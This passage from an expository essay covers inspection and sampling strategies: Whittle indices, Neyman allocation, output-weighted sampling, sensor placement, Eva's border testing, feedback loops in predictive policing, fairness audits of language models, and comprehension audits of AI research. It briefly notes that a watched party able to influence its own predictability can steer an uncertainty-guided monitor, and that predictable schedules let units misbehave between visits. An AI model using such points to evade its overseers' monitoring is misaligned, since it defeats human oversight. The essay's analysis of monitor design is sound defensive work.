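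By far the cheapest rule in their simulation used the Whittle index, the price at which a reading of a unit would be just worth buying at this moment. The monitor calculates this price for each unit separately and reads the one with the highest. If readings are exact, later costs count fully and the variance grows by 1 per period, the index at a whole-number variance v is (v + 1)(v + 2)/2, so it grows roughly with the square of the variance. Rescaled for other drift rates and weights, it is about

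w · v² / (2q)

Since v/q is the time since a unit's last reading, the monitor can compute the unit's index by multiplying its weight, its variance and that time. If two equally important units are equally uncertain, the one that drifts more slowly has the higher index, because a reading of it stays accurate for longer.

Dance and Silander became interested in the problem because of street parking. Meter payments are a cheap but poor guide to how full a street is. Portable cameras measure this well, but there are fewer cameras than streets.

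The square-root rule also appears in research on wireless networks, where a client's information ages until its next update. Kadota, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scheduling Policies for Minimizing Age of Information in Broadcast Wireless Networks*, consider a base station that updates one client at a time and sometimes fails. If it picks clients at random in proportion to √(α/p), where α is the client's weight and p the chance that a transmission succeeds, the weighted average age is less than twice the lowest any schedule could achieve. For a monitor, α corresponds to wq, so a unit whose readings succeed only a quarter of the time should get twice as many attempts as one with the same wq whose readings always succeed. They also prove that updating the client with the oldest information first is optimal when all clients are alike, so a monitor can use this simpler rule if its units drift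 at the same rate and matter equally.

All of this assumes that the effects of neglect get steadily worse. A search engine's stored copy of a web page, by contrast, is either current or out of date, with no degrees of staleness. *Online Algorithms for Estimating Change Rates of Web Pages* (2020) describes earlier work which found that the best policy may never visit the pages that change most often. Suppose one page changes at random about once a day and another about nine times, and the search engine can make one visit a day. Visiting only the slow page keeps its copy current 63% of the time, compared with 11% for the fast page if it gets all the visits. Splitting the visits is worse than giving them all to the slow page. A monitor that always checked the page most likely to be out of date would usually choose the fast one.

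### When most of the samples should go to the noisy group

Noise has mostly been a trap in the experiments described so far, but sometimes the noisiest place should get most of the attention. Suppose a company wants to know its average delivery time. It has two depots that handle equally many parcels. Delivery times have a standard deviation of 1 hour at the first and 9 hours at the second, and the company can check 100 parcels. If it checks n₁ parcels from the first depot and n₂ from the second, its estimate of the overall average has a variance of

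¼ · (1/n₁ + 81/n₂)

| Parcels from the steady depot | Parcels from the erratic depot | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 2.03 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 99 | 0.45 |

The best split is 10 and 90. With an even split, the company would have to check 164 parcels to get an equally good estimate. The general rule, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described in 1934 and which is called Neyman allocation, is to sample each group in proportion to its size times its standard deviation.

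Unlike the noise on a television, the erratic depot's noise affects the answer the company wants. More checks can't make the next delivery predictable, but they do give a more precise estimate of the average over many deliveries, which is fixed. The rule also leaves some checks for the other depot, whereas an agent that sought surprise would check all 100 parcels at the erratic depot and learn nothing about the other one.

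An information-gain rule can give either answer, depending on what the information is about. Suppose the company's initial uncertainty about each depot's average has a variance of 1 hour². To gain the most information about the two averages taken together, it should check 90 parcels at the steady depot and 10 at the erratic one. To gain the most about the overall average, it should check about 17 at the steady depot and 83 at the erratic one.

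Neyman allocation can also take harm into account. If A and B are used equally often and the monitor wants to estimate the average harm per use, it should divide inspections in proportion to the standard deviation of each one's harm. With failure rates of 50% and 1%, that standard deviation is 0.5 for A and 99.5 for B, so B should get 99.5% of the inspections. By contrast, the information-gain rule began with more than a hundred inspections of A.

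The weak point is that the monitor has to know the standard deviations beforehand. The usual solution is to estimate them from a small pilot sample, which works well for delivery times but poorly for rare disasters. If the monitor inspects B 20 times to find out how much its harm varies, it has an 82% chance of seeing no failures. It would then estimate a standard deviation of zero and stop inspecting B.

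### Sampling for rare and severe outcomes

Engineers have the same difficulty with rare events such as extreme waves or structural failures. A computer simulation of how a structure responds to one set of conditions may take days, so engineers can run only a few. They typically fit a statistical model to the results so far and use it to choose which conditions to simulate next.

*Output-weighted optimal sampling for Bayesian regression and rare event statistics* (Sapsis, 2019) shows why choosing by uncertainty alone works badly here. In linear regression with a known noise level, as with the well gauges, the outcomes measured so far don't affect the model's uncertainty. A rule that minimizes this uncertainty keeps sampling an uncertain input even if that input has no effect on the outcome. In Sapsis's example, the outcome is 0.1x₁ − 0.5x₂ and both inputs vary equally. The second input has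 five times the effect of the first, but the rule treats them alike.

The alternative is output-weighted sampling. Blanchard and Sapsis (2020), in *Output-Weighted Optimal Sampling for Bayesian Experimental Design and Uncertainty Quantification*, multiply the model's variance at each input x by a weight:

weight(x) = (probability of the input x) / (probability of the outcome predicted for x)

Both are probability densities in practice, but separate cases are easier to follow. Suppose a sea wall faces 100 equally likely combinations of wind and tide. The model predicts the same low water level for 98 of them and the same dangerously high level for the other two. The low level has a probability of 98%, so each calm combination gets a weight of 0.01/0.98, or about 0.01. The high level has a probability of 2%, so each storm combination gets a weight of 0.01/0.02, or 0.5. If the model is equally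 uncertain about all 100, each storm combination counts 49 times as much as each calm one.

The division comes from how Sapsis measures mistakes. The method compares the logarithms of probabilities, so confusing a chance of one in a thousand with one in a million counts as much as any other thousandfold mistake. The Kullback–Leibler divergence weights each difference by the outcome's probability, so mistakes about rare outcomes would hardly count.

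Blanchard and Sapsis tested the weighting on a simulated oscillator driven by random forces, running each rule 100 times. The weighted rules estimated the distribution of outcomes better than the unweighted ones at all three noise levels. Plain uncertainty sampling spread its points almost evenly and often went to the edges, like the straight-line learner earlier. A rule that weighted inputs only by their likelihood stayed in the middle and missed the extremes. The measure of success put extra emphasis on rare outcomes, which favors the method, though the method is also meant for those outcomes.

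The weight has two limitations for a monitor. It is higher for unusual outcomes, whether or not they are harmful, so the designer has to choose an outcome that measures harm. It also depends on the model's own predictions, so if the model wrongly predicts a low water level for one of the storms, that storm gets a weight of 0.01, the same as any calm day.

### A guaranteed share of random inspection

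Each of these rules uses a model to choose inspections, so if the model is wrong, inspectors can keep going to the wrong places. If the watched party can affect how predictable it is, it can also affect where a monitor guided by uncertainty looks. A simple safeguard is to assign some inspections at random.

Suppose a monitor responsible for 100 units can inspect 20 a week. Its model picks 16, and a lottery picks 4 of the other 84. A unit that the model never picks has a 1 in 21 chance of an inspection each week, and a 92% chance of at least one in a year. These odds hold however wrong the model is, as long as nobody can predict or influence the draw.

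The random inspections also make it possible to estimate how common faults are. Suppose the inspectors find faults in 10 of the 16 units that the model picked and in 1 of the 4 from the lottery. These 11 faults in 20 inspections can't simply be scaled up to 55 in 100, because the model picked units that looked suspicious. Each lottery unit had a 1 in 21 chance of selection, so the faulty one counts as 21 units, and the estimate is 10 + 21 = 31 faulty units. With only four draws the estimate is very rough, but it is right on average, even if the model is useless. Statisticians call this method inverse probability weighting. It works only if every unit has some chance of selection, because weighting can't correct for units that the inspectors could never have visited.

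Random readings can also correct the model itself. A few of them would have revealed the hump that the straight-line learner never measured.

A lottery may also deter misconduct, because a unit never knows that it is safe. If inspections came every 21 weeks on a fixed schedule, a unit could misbehave for 20 weeks and clean up before the next visit. If a unit instead has a 1 in 21 chance of inspection each week, and inspection always leads to a fine for misconduct, the fine must be more than 21 times the weekly gain from misconduct to deter it.

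Inspections by lot are less efficient, however, when the model is right. In the drift example, the average variance is inversely proportional to the number of well-placed readings. If one reading in five goes to the lottery, the variance rises by at most 25%, and by less if the random readings are useful too. Irregular timing also makes the information older. By the formula of Kadota and colleagues, information about a unit visited every 21 weeks is 11 weeks old on average, while a weekly chance of 1 in 21 raises that to 21 weeks, because some of the gaps are very long. This is why even the best schedule with fixed random shares can be up to twice as bad as the optimum. *Fresh-CSMA* (2022) notes that a rule that also considers the current ages is nearly optimal in practice, so there are good reasons to leave most inspections to such a rule.

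A random inspection guarantees that somebody looks, but they may find nothing. If B fails in 1% of its uses, an inspector has to watch 299 uses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At one inspected use per visit and one visit every 21 weeks, that would take about 120 years. The random selection can favor units whose failures would be more serious, and the estimates stay right on average if every unit has some chance of being selected and the monitor records the odds.

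## Sensors, inspections and audits of AI systems in practice

Few organizations choose measurements for information alone. A border agency wants to catch infected travelers and a tax office wants to recover unpaid tax, so their rules maximize those outcomes, and reducing uncertainty is secondary. Sensor placement comes closest to measuring only for information, because the people who install sensors often just want an accurate map.

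### Thermometers in an office

In *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes* (2008), Krause, Singh and Guestrin studied where to put a few thermometers in the offices of Intel's Berkeley research lab. The usual method, maximum entropy sampling, added sensors one at a time where the predictions of a model fitted to early readings were most uncertain.

Putting sensors at the set of spots with the highest entropy leaves the least uncertainty about the other spots. This is because the total entropy of all the spots is fixed, and it equals the entropy of the spots with sensors plus the uncertainty that remains about the rest. In practice, though, this method puts sensors along the walls, because the spots that reveal least about one another are the ones farthest apart. A thermometer by the wall is less useful because part of the area it could describe lies outside the room.

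The catch is that a spot with a sensor drops off the list of spots to predict. The rule gets credit for measuring a spot that is hard to predict, even if the reading reveals nothing about anywhere else. Krause and colleagues instead maximize the mutual information between the spots A that have sensors and the remaining spots R, a measure that two statisticians had proposed in 1984:

I(A; R) = H(R) − H(R | A)

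Like EPIG, this counts only information about things that somebody still needs to predict.

Suppose a corridor has five spots in a row, each with a temperature variance of 1. Neighboring spots have a correlation of 0.8, spots two apart have 0.8², and so on. Somebody can install two exact thermometers:

| Position of the thermometers | Correlation between them | Information about the other three spots | Variance left at the other three, summed |
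|---|---|---|---|
| Both ends | 0.41 | 1.34 bits | 1.06 |
| Second and fourth spots | 0.64 | 1.81 bits | 0.94 |

The entropy rule picks the two ends because their readings are the least correlated. Mutual information picks the second and fourth spots, which each have neighbors on both sides. This leaves 11% less variance than the entropy rule's choice.

Krause and colleagues tested both rules on readings from 46 of the lab's sensors, using three days of data to fit the model and the next two to check its predictions. They also used daily rainfall from 167 regions of Washington and Oregon between 1949 and 1994. In an earlier version of the paper, Guestrin, Krause and Singh explain that the rules could choose only from places that already had a sensor, so that there were true values to compare with the predictions.

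Mutual information gave smaller errors than the entropy rule in almost every comparison. For rainfall, the entropy rule often needed several more sensors to predict equally well. Krause and colleagues published the errors as curves without a table, and they left out error bars because successive readings aren't independent. The size of the advantage is therefore hard to estimate, but mutual information did better in both datasets. Of the other methods they tried, only a classical design aimed at particular target locations beat mutual information, which was used to cover the whole area. It did so slightly, on a subset of 111 rainfall regions.

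The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of rule. A simple model assumes that correlation depends only on distance, while a more flexible one lets it vary from place to place, as it does across a mountain range. The flexible model predicted rainfall better after learning from 20 sensors than the simple one did after learning from 160. Critics of mutual information had argued in the 1990s that it requires an accurate model of the entire area. These results suggest that they were right, though the flexible model came much closer to meeting that requirement.

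Finding the best set of spots for sensors is computationally intractable in general. But each new sensor adds less information than it would have added to a smaller set, so choosing sensors one at a time is guaranteed to get at least about 63% of the maximum information if the grid of possible spots is fine enough. In a test small enough to find the best set, with up to five sensors in 16 possible spots, this method was never more than 5% below the best.

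### Weather stations in Antarctica

In *Environmental Sensor Placement with Convolutional Gaussian Neural Processes*, Andersson, Bruinsma and colleagues (2023) used a still more flexible model called a neural process. This is a neural network that takes readings from any set of places and outputs a forecast for any other set, including how the errors should correlate. They trained it on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines a climate model with observations. The network learned by itself that temperatures on either side of Antarctica's coastline or its main mountain range are only weakly correlated.

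They then started with the locations of 79 real stations and added ten imaginary ones, chosen from 1,365 candidate sites. Three of the rules they tried maximize the expected fall in uncertainty over the whole continent, with uncertainty measured as the average variance, the entropy of each site taken separately, or the joint entropy of all the sites.

Because ERA5 covers every site, Andersson and colleagues could also check how accurately each rule predicted the benefit of a new station. They revealed the ERA5 temperature at each candidate site and measured how much the forecasts improved. The correlation between predicted and actual benefit was 0.93 for the first two measures and 0.90 for the third. From the fifth new station on, each of the three rules reduced the kind of error it targeted clearly more than the simple strategy of building as far as possible from existing stations.

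A simple Gaussian process, in which correlation depends only on the difference between two positions, calculated benefits that were no better a guide than distance, and it proposed nearly the same sites as the distance strategy. An intermediate model reduced its typical temperature error by 0.79 °C, slightly more than the neural process's 0.77 °C, but its error had started 0.60 °C higher.

The high correlations are encouraging for information rules, since in the field nobody can measure the benefit of a station before it is built. But the researchers used ERA5, which has no instrument noise, as both the training data and the truth, and they tried only one starting network. The study therefore can't show how well the rules would work with an unreliable station, or in places where ERA5 is wrong.

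### Travelers at the Greek border

In the summer of 2020, Greece reopened to tourists but could test only about a sixth of arriving households for COVID-19. From August through October, a system called Eva chose whom to test at all 40 points of entry. In *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues give Eva's objective as the expected number of infected travelers caught over the whole period.

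Uncertainty matters for this objective because today's tests decide what the system will know tomorrow. If Eva had tested only the travelers who seemed riskiest, it would soon have had no recent data on anyone else, and an outbreak in a country with moderate risk could have gone unnoticed. It worked in a daily loop:

1. Eva sorted travelers into types, by country and occasionally by region.
2. It estimated how common infection was in each type from about two weeks of test results. Only about 2 in 1,000 tests were positive, so for types with few tests it moved the estimate towards the overall average.
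3. It gave each type a score that combined the estimated infection rate with a bonus for uncertainty. Tests went one by one to the type with the highest score that still had untested travelers.
4. Laboratories returned the results one or two days later, and Eva updated its estimates.

The delay in the fourth step could have undermined the third. Suppose a type has a low but very uncertain infection rate. A few tests would reduce the uncertainty, but until the results arrive, the uncertainty and the bonus stay the same, so the system keeps assigning tests to that type. The same team's *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions* explains that Eva avoided this by updating its beliefs after assigning a test as though the expected result had already arrived. If a belief rests on the equivalent of 500 tests and another 500 are pending, this update leaves the estimated rate unchanged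 but reduces its standard deviation by about 29%.

The team recalculated the assignments for September 1, 2020 without this step. The system would have tested more than half of the travelers from a country with an estimated 0.54 infections per thousand, but only about 30% of those from a country with 2.89. With the step included, it tested nearly everyone from the second country and very few from the first. Without it, the bonus for uncertainty led to the same waste as with the noisy well gauge, whose variance was constantly renewed. Nothing was wrong with the model of infection, but the system didn't account for the information that tests already done would provide.

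Bastani and colleagues estimate how many infections other methods would have caught with the same number of tests. The table gives the number that Eva found for each one found by the alternative:

| Alternative | August and September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1.85 | 1.36 |
| By reported cases per capita | 1.45 | 1.09 |
| By reported deaths per capita | 1.37 | 1.13 |
| By share of positive tests in the home country | 1.25 | 1.14 |

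Nobody ran the alternatives, so the figures are estimated using inverse probability weighting, which corrects for unequal chances of inspection. The advantage of targeting shrank in October because there were fewer travelers and the tests covered about 31% of arrivals instead of 18%. The advantage would disappear if a country could test everyone.

The comparison doesn't show how much Eva's exploratory tests contributed, because none of these alternatives is Eva without them. There is indirect evidence that they were useful. When the team used public statistics to predict which countries had an infection rate above 0.5% among travelers, it did barely better than guessing. Public statistics therefore could not easily replace Eva's own test results, and travelers from countries that looked safe had to be tested too. Some officials at first considered these tests wasteful, but charts showing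 how high the rate might be in a little-tested country helped to persuade them.

Large-scale use of this kind is still unusual. The review *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management* found that only a few of the studies it covered had solved large problems in practice, and highlighted Eva as one of them.

### Tax returns and police patrols

The US Internal Revenue Service faces a similar conflict, because it wants its audits to find unpaid tax but also needs to estimate how much goes unpaid nationwide. Henderson and colleagues (2023) worked with the agency on a method, described in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, that maximizes the money found under the condition that the national estimate stays right on average. On the agency's data, it found about as much money as methods without that condition, though it still required audits of some returns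 that didn't look suspicious.

Predictive policing systems send patrols where they predict the most crime, without accounting for how uncertain those predictions are. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) proves in a simplified model that a system that learns from the crimes its own patrols discover can keep sending them back to the same neighborhood, almost regardless of the true crime rates.

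Suppose a city has two districts, and a patrol in the first is twice as likely to discover an incident as a patrol in the second. Each district has 10 recorded incidents to begin with, and the city sends patrols in proportion to the records. A fair split would give the first district two-thirds of the patrols. But the first district gains records faster both because there is more to find and because more patrols are looking. If A and B are the numbers of records, then on average

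A/10 = (B/10)²

so when the second district reaches 100 records, the first has 1,000 and receives 91% of the patrols. Its share keeps rising towards 100%. If the districts are equally risky, the split instead depends on which one happened to record more incidents early on.

Inverse probability weighting also corrects this. The records then grow in a ratio of two to one, and the split settles at two-thirds. Ensign and colleagues get the same result by randomly discarding some incidents from the district with more patrols. They also find that residents' crime reports weaken the loop but don't remove it.

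A rule that sent patrols where uncertainty was highest would do the opposite. As records from the first district piled up, it would start sending patrols to the second, where it had less data. This is the best practical reason to give uncertainty some weight in an inspection system, even one whose aim is to catch offenders.

### Fairness audits of language models

An auditor who tests a commercial language model usually can't see inside it and pays for every query. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) try to use fewer queries by choosing ones that narrow the uncertainty about a single number.

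That number is the difference in a model's accuracy between two groups of people. For a model that scores comments for hate speech, accuracy is how often it scores a randomly chosen hateful comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If it does so 90% of the time for comments about one group and 76% of the time for comments about another, the gap is 0.14. The auditor needs a pool of comments whose correct labels and groups are already known.

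The method, called BAFA, repeats three steps:

1. The auditor trains two small language models to imitate the large one. Both have to match its scores closely on every comment queried so far, but one makes the gap as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible.
2. The two gaps form an interval, and its midpoint is the current estimate. If the imitations give gaps of 0.20 and 0.06, for example, the estimate is 0.13, give or take 0.07.
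3. The auditor queries the comments on which the two imitations disagree most, and then trains them again.

This is the idea behind BALD, with two extreme models in place of a whole distribution.

Hartmann and colleagues tested BAFA on two models. One was a hate-speech classifier that they had deliberately biased, with a gap of about 0.14. The other was GPT-4.1-mini, which had to match biographies to professions and had a gap of 0.02 to 0.045. The table shows how many queries each method needed before its average error over 20 runs fell below a threshold. Stratified sampling draws at random within each group and label.

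| Method | Hate speech, error 0.02 | Hate speech, error 0.05 | Biographies, error 0.02 | Biographies, error 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAFA | 144 | 80 | 340 | 148 |
| Two imitations, stratified queries | 457 | 137 | 512 | 210 |
| Stratified sampling alone | 5,956 | 452 | 1,748 | 212 |

The headline result, in the first column, is that BAFA needed 41 times fewer queries than stratified sampling. Most of that reduction came from the two imitations, which by themselves cut the number of queries by a factor of 13. Choosing the queries cut it by another factor of three. For the biographies, the factors were 3.4 and 1.5. The figure of 41 is imprecise, because the 95% interval for stratified sampling runs from 1,268 to 7,652 queries. At the looser threshold for biographies, BAFA had only a small lead, and one of the simplified versions beat it with 100 queries.

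The two cases may differ because the imitations and the hate-speech classifier are both based on the language model BERT, so the imitations could match the classifier well. GPT-4.1-mini is a very different system. If the small models can't imitate it, they are misspecified, and the true gap may lie outside the interval. An error of 0.02 may also be as large as the gap itself.

BAFA's queries are efficient for measuring the one gap that the auditor chose, but they may reveal little about a third group or a different kind of unfairness. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue that audits should continuously estimate the risk that a deployed system breaks a stated requirement, and they show how much the result depends on how that requirement is stated. When the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that US courts use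 to predict reoffending, it found that Black defendants were more often wrongly labeled high-risk. The developer replied that a given score meant the same thing for every group. More data wouldn't have settled the disagreement, because the two sides were measuring different things.

### Audits of what AI researchers understand

Audits can also test whether people understand their own work. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note that AI now writes at least three-quarters of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and worry that the people responsible no longer understand it. They propose that independent auditors select a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and question the team about it in something like an oral exam. The team could not use AI to answer. If it failed, the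 company would have to pause the release of any system that depends on the work until the team understood it.

The auditors have a limited budget and a lot of discretion. They can choose work because it is important or new, because a part of the company hasn't had an audit lately, or because automated measurements suggest that nobody reviewed it properly. They choose mostly by judging risk and have no formula to maximize. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some figures that could help, such as how often people had to step in during AI agents' work. But according to Bodkin and colleagues, neither company has proposed a level at which these figures would trigger limits.

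Bodkin and colleagues also consider it desirable to select some audits at random or by stratified sampling across the organization, so that auditors can follow trends, but they don't say what share of audits this should be. They calculate that if a quarter of all work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. This is correct, since the chance that all 17 pass is 0.75¹⁷, or about 0.8%. With 16 audits, the chance of finding a failure would be just under 99%.

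The figure depends heavily on the failure rate. Here are the chances that 17 random audits find at least one failure:

| Share of work that would fail | Chance of finding at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 25% | 99.2% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 5% | 58% |
| 1% | 16% |

Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that at low failure rates, auditors have to rely on signs of risk to find problems early. They also assume that failures are independent of one another, which matters less than it seems. If auditors draw each piece of work at random from a large pool, the chance of drawing a failure is the same whether failures are spread out or concentrated in one team. The result does depend on auditors recognizing the failures they see. If they miss a fifth, the 99.2% falls to 97.7%.

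The size of the random portion matters more. If only 5 of the 17 audits are random, they have a 76% chance of finding at least one failure at a 25% failure rate. The other twelve may well find more, since the auditors chose riskier targets for them, but nobody can calculate those odds in advance.

Finding one failure is also much easier than estimating the failure rate. If 4 of 17 random audits fail, the estimated rate is 24%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 50%. The rate could double from one quarter to the next without the audits clearly showing it. Tracking trends, the stated purpose of the random audits, would therefore take far more than 17 audits a quarter.

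The proposal protects the random audits from the auditors' judgment. While preparing, auditors may drop a case if the risk looks low or the team seems to know its work, but they must go ahead with any case that a sampling requirement selected.
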